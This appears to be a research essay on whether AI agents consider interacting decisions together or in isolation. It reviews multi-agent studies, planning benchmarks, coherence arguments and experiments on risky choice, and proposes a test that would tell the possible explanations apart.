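Splitting a problem also works better when the dependence between its parts is weak or runs in one direction. If it is weak, a rough or outdated summary does little harm. For example, if the firm plans one project using an estimate of the others' total effort that is off by 1, that project's effort changes by 0.1 and the firm loses only 0.005. If the dependence runs in one direction, the agent can work backwards and calculate each summary once, as it does in dynamic bracketing. In the robot's first maze, the distances from the doors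 to the goal don't depend on anything in the first room, so the exit charges need no revision. When each part depends on the other, the agent usually has to go back and forth between them and may never reach a stable answer, as the firm's first attempt shows.

Finally, the quantities that the parts share should be additive. One total can represent any number of separate uses of staff hours, but a total count of left and right shoes leaves out whether they make pairs.

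If values can take any form, there may be no short summary. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal consider two parties who divide indivisible items between them, each knowing only its own values. They prove that any exchange of messages that always finds the best division must also reveal a price for every possible bundle of items. With 30 items, that is more than a billion prices. The result applies only to finding the best division. If each extra item is worth less to a party the more it already has, the greedy algorithm guarantees at least half of the best total value, and each party only has to report how much the next item would add.

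## How current AI agents split and combine work

A language model is a program that continues text, and a language-model agent runs one in a loop. The model reads a record of the task so far and writes its next action, such as a web search. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The model's context window is the text it can read at once. When a task doesn't fit in that window or takes too long, developers split it up. They may start each step with a fresh context, replace old parts of the record with a summary, or give parts of the task to subagents, copies of the model with their own contexts.

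Splitting work amounts to narrow bracketing only when one part lacks information it needs from another. In an example from *Global Coherence* (2026), two agents share a budget of 10. Each plans to spend 6 and checks only its own spending against the budget, so both checks pass and the agents spend 12 in total. A ledger that checks the total before every purchase would prevent this. So would a quota of 5 for each agent, but then neither could spend 6 even if the other spent nothing.

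*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) combines the two methods to plan trips. A coordinator divides the trip into days and suggests a budget for each, and a separate planner works on each day. The planners can't read each other's reasoning, which keeps one planner's early mistakes from spreading to the rest. But a shared monitor checks every booking against the total budget, which is the main link between the days. The total budget is the same kind of short summary that lets a firm's projects share staff.

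### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured when splitting helps. They compared five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does everything in one context.
- Independent: several agents work without communicating, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to subagents, then checks and combines the results.
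- Decentralised: the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

They ran these arrangements on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools. The table shows how much two kinds of team raised or lowered the success rate, as a percentage of a single agent's rate.

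| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
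| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, one subagent can study the news, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent reads the same material in sequence and covers less of it. In PlanCraft, a single agent can make a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe takes one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do.

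Kim and colleagues attribute the PlanCraft team's failure to its agents spending their limited computing on messages instead of on the task. The failure therefore didn't come from one part of the team lacking information that another part had. A team can do badly without bracketing narrowly, and a single agent can overlook things in its own context. Kim and colleagues report that single agents left out facts they had already established at a rate of 16–25%, compared with about 8% for centralised teams.

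Kim and colleagues meant to give every arrangement the same computing budget, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.) But they report that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, although both succeeded about 46% of the time. The teams must therefore have used more tokens in total, perhaps on messages. If so, the extra computing may explain part of their gains on financial analysis, and they did worse on PlanCraft despite it.

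Adding agents tended to hurt when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. The rule held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But decentralised teams gained 5.6% on Workbench, where single agents were well above the threshold, and centralised teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where single agents were below it.

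The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding because one term in their model stays significant after adjusting for correlation between results on the same benchmark. That term shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The term that measures whether extra agents help less on those tasks was not significant under the same adjustment.

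Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to estimate error amplification, which is how much extra work coordination failures caused. It was 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. Failure rates differed much less. A single agent failed 53% of the time on average, and independent agents failed 63% of the time. Once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

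Their full model explains 37.3% of the variation in success among configurations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the measures of coordination add little. The full model is better at ranking arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit the model, and it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had not been fitted to.

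### A million steps, one at a time

Some tasks can be split much further than a team of four would split them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Disks move one at a time between three pegs, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves.

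Each move went to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only the instructions, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next copy. Several copies answered each step, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The system also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

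Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other. Requiring a lead of k votes then gives the right answer with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Without voting, a model that makes one error in a thousand steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system completed the puzzle without error.

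Voting is affordable only because each copy handles one move. Giving each copy ten thousand moves would cost more than ten thousand times as much at this error rate, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. A copy would almost always make a mistake somewhere in the sequence, so correct sequences would rarely collect enough votes.

This split is extreme, but it isn't narrow bracketing, because the position of the disks and the strategy determine the next move, so remembering earlier moves wouldn't help a copy choose better. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the copies never had to work out how the moves fit together. The result shows that a model can carry out a very long plan in tiny pieces, but it doesn't show that a model can find such a plan that way.

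Even with a complete description of the position, considering one move at a time can fail. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, where two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces in each block, the swap takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting lowers accuracy on those few moves. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right answer to 23%.

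Pushkin and Abbé have the model look ahead when the copies disagree. It writes out the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and the system takes votes on the current move from these longer sequences. This gives the model a chance to correct a bad move that leads to a contradiction later on. o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces a side using this method, but none with voting on single moves. Writing the whole solution in one response generally worked even less well than taking one move at a time, so the best bracket was longer than one move but shorter than the whole solution.

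### When the parts affect each other

The puzzles have one correct strategy, which the researchers knew in advance. In most real work, an agent has to revise its plan as it works on the parts. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write a program together with a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. Their subgoal system writes the program, breaks the proof into separate claims and gives each claim to its own prover. A prover that considers its claim unprovable can request a change to the program. The system then revises the program and keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

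They compared the subgoal system with sequential agents, which write a program and proof, read the error messages and try again. To test how far each method benefited from extra computing, they gave GPT-5 a fixed number of calls and checked whether one long attempt or two shorter ones would solve more problems. One long attempt was better up to about 1,200 calls with the subgoal system, but only up to 22 with sequential agents.

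The subgoal system can therefore keep building on one attempt for much longer, but it doesn't necessarily solve more problems. With three of the four models that Gloeckle and colleagues tested in both setups, sequential agents solved more problems, even with half the limit on total turns. The table shows the share of problems solved on adapted versions of two benchmarks.

| Model | Verina, sequential | Verina, subgoals | Clever, sequential | Clever, subgoals |
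|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The subgoal system's most impressive result was a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting method whose proof is hard enough to have filled whole papers. The system used 357 subagents to produce it, but the models had failed on Heapsort until Gloeckle and colleagues divided it by hand into three procedures and wrote a specification for each. A specification contains all the information about a procedure that the other parts need, so the researchers had already worked out where to divide the work and what information the parts should share.

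### One agent with many skills

If all the agents in a team share the same information, a single agent may be able to do all their work. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) replaced each team member with a skill, which consists of written instructions for one kind of subtask and a description that helps the model decide when to use it. For example, a team of a coder, a critic and a refiner becomes one agent that writes code, criticises it and improves it in a single response.

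Li gives three conditions under which a single agent can exactly replace a team. The team's agents must be able to take turns without losing information, their answers must depend only on a history they all share, and they must all use the same model. The team then has no information that the single agent lacks, so dividing the work creates no narrow brackets, and merging it mainly saves messages.

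In tests with GPT-4o mini on three benchmarks, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens than the team on average and took about half as long. It answered 92% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with the team's 94%, and 88% of questions that require several facts, compared with the team's 84%. Both scored 100% on programming, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked.

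A single agent doesn't reproduce the behaviour of a team whose members debate as opponents, hold private information or produce independent answers for the system to choose from. Meyerson and colleagues' voting depends on independence, because a copy that had read the earlier votes might repeat their mistakes. But when agents have a common goal, hiding information from one another usually makes the result worse, so a single agent that sees everything may do better than a team whose members hold private information.

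A single agent also has to choose the right skill. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that models chose accurately until the library reached a certain size, then accuracy fell sharply. Similar skill descriptions lowered accuracy further. Models did better when they chose a category first and then a skill within it. Even an agent that keeps all its work in one context may therefore need to split the choice of what to do next into steps.

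### Plans that share a budget

Many benchmarks check whether an agent gets each step right. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the steps fit together. Its travel tasks require a schedule for several days, accurate to the minute, that stays within a total budget. Its shopping tasks require the best basket of goods, with coupons that make the best choice of one item depend on the others. For example, a shirt that costs £5 more than the cheapest one could raise the total enough to qualify for a £10 discount. An agent that looks for the best price on each item separately would miss the discount.

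The best model in the original study, GPT-5.2, had a combined score of 85.8 out of 100 on the travel tasks, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct parts into a coherent whole. Unrelated errors can also produce such a gap. GPT-5.2's average pass rate across eight practical checks was 88.5%, and it met all the user's requests in 83.3% of plans. If these successes had been independent, about 31% of plans would have passed everything, close to the actual 35.0%.

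An analysis of 140 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Opus provides more direct evidence. Problems with the plan as a whole were the most common type of error, with 101 cases in travel and 52 in shopping (one attempt could contain several). Some of these were failures to find the cheapest combination of goods and coupons, as narrow bracketing would produce. But Zhang and colleagues also counted overlapping appointments and too many restaurants of the same type in this category, so the totals don't show how often the agent failed to consider a trade-off.

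Newer models have done much better on complete plans. On the March 2026 leaderboard from Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team that runs the benchmark, Claude 4.6 Opus got 61.5% of travel plans and 56.2% of shopping baskets entirely right. Its combined travel score was 83.2, slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, so its errors were concentrated in fewer plans. If its errors had been independent, only about 24% of its travel plans would have been fully correct. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are a minimum for what AI can do now.

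Two other benchmarks from 2026 test similar abilities. *TravelEval* scores itineraries on six dimensions by simulating the whole trip, and reports that leading models had difficulty balancing all six. *WorldTravel* has agents gather information from pages that resemble real booking sites, and the time of one museum visit can make the rest of the day's plan impossible.

To stay within a shared budget, an agent also has to predict how much the rest of the task will use. *BAGEN* (2026) had five leading models estimate this repeatedly as they worked. Their estimates were too optimistic, and they were slow to predict that they would fail. Models that did well on the tasks did not necessarily estimate well. An agent could therefore consider the total budget in every decision and still exceed it because its estimates of later use are wrong.

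### Inability or choice?

None of these studies isolates a model that could have combined its decisions and chose not to. In the team experiments, the researchers decided what information each agent would see. In the planning benchmarks, one agent could see everything it had found, but a bad plan might result from a missed search, an arithmetic mistake or too many combinations to check. Extra deliberation clearly helps, as GPT-5.2 got 35.0% of travel plans fully right at its highest reasoning setting and 0.4% with reasoning turned off. But at the highest setting it also looked up far more information, with about 224 tool calls per task, so the improvement doesn't show that it started weighing decisions against each other.

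Ellis and Freeman faced the same uncertainty about why people bracket narrowly. The possible causes should be easier to separate in a language model, because researchers can put the same question to fresh copies as often as they like. They could give a model both of Tversky and Kahneman's decisions in one prompt and ask other copies to calculate the four joint results. If the copies calculated correctly but the model still chose A and D, an inability to add would not explain the choice. Researchers could then tell the model that B and C together pay more than A and D, to test whether it had lacked the information that combining the decisions mattered. They could also charge it for each token of reasoning and see whether it brackets more narrowly as the charge rises.

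## Whether greater capability would widen the brackets

A more capable agent can usually deliberate more for the same money, so by the break-even rule for widening a search, it should consider more decisions together. When an evaluation cost 1p, the firm with twelve projects did best by searching them in groups of four. If evaluations became 32 times cheaper, groups of six would be worthwhile. Higher stakes have the same effect, so the firm would also move to groups of six if evaluations still cost 1p but its projects were worth 32 times as much.

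Training may push agents the same way. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the score depends on the total result, clashing choices will lower it, and training will favour habits that avoid clashes even if nobody has diagnosed the clashes. But if developers score each part of a task separately, training rewards the agent for ignoring the other parts, as it did for Dietterich's robot that left the room by the nearest door.

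Models in which attention takes effort also predict that, as this effort falls, an agent should start by considering the interactions that are most valuable to know about.

### Why exhaustive search widens slowly

Suppose an agent can afford B evaluations and each decision has k options. If it compares every combination, the largest bracket it can handle has

g = log B / log k

decisions. A thousandfold increase in computing therefore adds three decisions if each has ten options, and about ten if each has two. If the agent's computing doubled every year, its brackets would gain one ten-way decision roughly every 3.3 years.

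Agents are taking on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

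Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in an hour-long task, each with ten options, and has just enough computing power to compare all the combinations. A 27-hour task would contain 270 such decisions. With a thousand times as much computing power, the agent could compare all the combinations of 13 decisions. Its brackets would be wider than before, but each would cover only about 5% of the task.

Long tasks also tend to contain decisions that interact. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Longer time horizons are therefore evidence that agents are getting better at handling interacting decisions. But an agent can debug a system by remembering what it has tried, without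 comparing combinations of fixes. It also needs only a solution that passes the tests, which may be far from the best one.

Exhaustive search is also a poor way to use extra computing power. The table shows how many decisions each method can handle with a trillion evaluations and with a thousand times as many.

| Method | A trillion evaluations | A thousand times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination, ten options each | 12 | 15 |
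| Every combination, two options each | 39 | 49 |
| Every pair of decisions, ten options each | 141,000 | 4.5 million |
| Dynamic bracketing, six ten-way decisions per bracket | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Greedy algorithm, ten options each | 100 billion | 100 trillion |

The faster methods either give up the guarantee of finding the best combination or work only on problems with the right structure. A capable agent may therefore gain more from recognising such structure than from comparing more combinations. The firm, for instance, reduced the evaluations it needed from a trillion to a few hundred by using the fact that its projects affect each other only through their total.

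Splitting a task has other advantages that cheap computing doesn't remove. Copies of a model can work on separate parts at the same time, which matters if somebody is waiting for the result. An agent can also check the parts one by one. Suppose a task has 27 parts and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without checks, it completes the task correctly 25% of the time. If it can test each part and redo it once if necessary, it succeeds 93% of the time. If it can test only the finished whole and redo everything once, it succeeds 44% of the time. The tests have to cover how the parts depend on each other, though, or they will pass parts that are incompatible.

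### Three predictions

These considerations suggest that greater capability will have different effects on different problems:

- Agents will fully combine small, explicit joint choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair or Ellis and Freeman's shopping problem, checking every combination costs almost nothing. If highly capable agents still chose dominated combinations in such cases, this prediction would be wrong.
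- Agents will keep large numbers of weakly linked decisions separate, but share prices, budgets or summaries between them. If agents merged such decisions into one search as computing got cheaper, or kept the parts in complete isolation, this would be wrong.
- Agents will handle large, tightly linked problems with heuristics whose choices fit no utility function. If their choices on such problems fitted one function closely and were also near the best available, this would be wrong.

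The prediction about small choices is the safest, because considering them together requires little more than addition and a reason to do it. The prediction about weakly linked decisions assumes that a short summary is enough to coordinate the parts. The prediction about tightly linked problems is the least certain, because it relies on Camara's theorems, which concern the hardest cases. The problems that agents meet in practice may have enough structure to be much easier.

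### Mistakes that people could predict

The prediction about small choices resembles a more general argument about advanced AI. The Arbital article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent's choices.

This argument, like the coherence argument that Bales rejects, starts with sure losses. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose might pay $50 for each of three taxi rides and end up where they started, $150 poorer. Training, programmers or the agent itself will tend to remove such behaviour if a better alternative is easy to find.

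Arbital accepts that no limited agent can be perfectly consistent. For example, an agent might think a theorem unlikely until it hears a useful lemma, and then give the theorem and lemma together a higher probability than it had given the theorem alone. The article therefore claims only that capable agents will appear consistent to people. If people can predict that an agent will make a mistake, the agent can predict it too, and a mistake serious enough for people to care about is worth avoiding.

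This argument supports the prediction about small choices. A person can see within a minute that A with D is worse than B with C, so a highly optimised agent should see it too. But the argument doesn't imply that the agent can find the best of an insurer's 10³⁰ sets of contracts, because people can't find it either. An agent could look like a broad bracketer to everyone who checked its choices and still miss many interactions in its largest problems.

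Some mistakes are also much easier to point out than to find. A critic needs only one group of decisions that combine badly, while an agent with 1,000 decisions has about 8 trillion groups of five to check. A critic who built the problem around a hidden solution has an even greater advantage.

Arbital allows for an exception if the process that improves the agent is sure to fail to detect some kind of inconsistency. Grading each part of a task separately could create this exception, because a clash between two parts would never lower the agent's score. The agent would also have to miss the inconsistency when improving itself, or it might correct the habit its training left in place.

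### Could more capable systems be less coherent?

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the opposite view, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called it the "hot mess theory of intelligence". To test it, he asked volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning to list 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what each one does.

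Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. But they disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that people may find it harder to tell what a more intelligent creature is trying to do. A less coherent agent could still be more effective. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share of them it applies to a consistent goal halves, it achieves about five times as much.

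This could happen with bracketing. Camara's greedy agent can far outperform a narrow bracketer, although its choices fit no utility function. An agent that became more capable by adopting such methods would take more interactions into account but look less coherent by the raters' definition.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models each task repeatedly, generally at least 30 times. They split each model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which is the scatter between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose errors are entirely due to scatter.

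Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since among attempts at the same question, the longer ones also had a much larger share of error from variance, with about the same accuracy. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The experiments used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best.

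*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this measure has little to do with what people usually mean by coherence. A model that is almost never wrong can still score close to 1 if its few errors are scattered, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The "Hot Mess" researchers replied that they had studied only "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of their writing had overstated its implications for AI alignment.

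Error-incoherence can even be misleading about bracketing. An agent that chooses A with D every time always makes the same mistake, so it scores 0. An agent that starts its search at random points and usually finds the best combination may score much higher, because its few errors vary. The study therefore gives little reason to expect more capable agents to bracket more narrowly.

Agents have a reason to keep the parts of a long task short. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. An agent can average its answers for a short part before acting on the result, but it can't average irreversible actions it has already taken.

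### What tests of risky choice can't show

Studies of how models choose between gambles seem to offer more direct evidence. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models a series of choices between two options and compared their answers with those of 360 people and a risk-neutral agent, which always picks the option with the higher expected payoff.

The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, chose much as the risk-neutral agent did, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their answers often changed with the order of the options or with whether the question described gains or losses. People had a correlation of 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons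 between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused the difference between the two groups of models.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that models complied with the four axioms of expected utility theory more often when they reasoned before answering. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, also switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment.

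These tests do not show that reasoning models bracket broadly. They present one decision at a time, and they suggest that the models are close to risk-neutral, the only attitude to risk that makes narrow bracketing harmless even when gambles are correlated. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, the expected value is £2.40 for A, £2.50 for B, and −£7.50 for both C and D. A risk-neutral agent will therefore choose B with either C or D, whether it considers the decisions separately or together. A reasoning model that avoids A with D may only be maximising expected money.

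Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove a general version of this point. If an agent values every total at exactly the sum of what it would pay for the parts, none of its choices can reveal how it brackets, but for any other preferences, some choice can.

One of Tak and colleagues' other results suggests a way round the problem. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to a similar bet with unknown odds. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and draws one ball from a bag with an unknown mix of red and black balls. A model then faces two choices:

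- £98 if the coin lands heads, or £100 if the ball is red
- £98 if the coin lands tails, or £100 if the ball is black

If the model is averse enough to unknown odds to accept the slightly smaller prizes, narrow bracketing will lead it to take both coin bets, which together pay exactly £98, when the two bets on the ball would have paid exactly £100. The uncertainty disappears when the two choices are considered together, so taking the coin bets would show that the model had considered them separately.

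### An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

Another way to avoid the problem is to make the payoff depend on how the choices combine, so that even an agent that maximises expected money has to consider them together. Researchers could use the firm's projects for this: give a model the full payoff rule, ask it to set the effort for each project, and compare its total payoff with the best possible one.

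Researchers would have to vary the number of projects separately from the strength of the interactions. If the interaction strength t is fixed, adding projects also adds interactions, so a larger loss might not come from having more decisions to make. With n projects, a narrow bracketer loses a share s² of the best result, where s = t(n − 1). Researchers could keep s at 0.5 by setting t to 0.5 for two projects, 0.05 for 11 and 0.005 for 101, so that narrow bracketing would lose 25% in each case. They could also repeat the test with other values of s to see whether models ignore weak interactions and account for strong ones.

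The model's choices would show how much of the interaction it had considered. If it takes a share b into account, it sets each project's effort at

x = 1/(1 + bs).

With s = 0.5, a narrow bracketer chooses an effort of 1 and a broad bracketer chooses 0.67. An effort of 0.8 means b is 0.5, but the loss is only 4%, so a model could ignore half of the interaction and still do nearly as well as possible. Researchers should therefore report b as well as the loss.

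Identical projects mainly test whether the model detects the interaction, because a single formula gives the answer when all the projects are the same. Researchers could test how well it searches by making each project all-or-nothing and giving every pair a random interaction, so that the result can't be calculated from a single total. An ordinary computer can still find the best combination of 25 such projects by checking all 34 million combinations.

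Researchers should also set limits on thinking and assign them at random. Sorting a model's answers by how long it happened to think would be misleading, because Hägele and colleagues found that naturally longer answers were much more scattered, while larger thinking budgets slightly reduced the scatter in most models. Repeating each question, as they did, would also be useful. A model that puts too much effort into the projects in every attempt is probably neglecting the interaction, whereas errors in both directions look more like arithmetic mistakes.

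The table shows what researchers should expect under three explanations for a model's losses if they deduct points from the model's score for each token of reasoning.

| Explanation | Higher limit on thinking | Lower charge for thinking | More projects, same s | Hint that the projects interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is saving effort | Little change | Loss falls | Loss rises | Little change |
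| It doesn't notice the interaction | Little change | Little change | Little change | Loss falls |
| It runs out of time to search | Loss falls slowly | Little change | Loss rises | Little change |

Running the same tests on successive models from one developer would show whether brackets widen with capability. When projects are identical, b should approach 1 however many there are. When projects interact randomly and a model compares every combination, a thousandfold increase in computing should let it solve exactly for only about ten more projects. A larger gain would mean that the model had found a better way to search.
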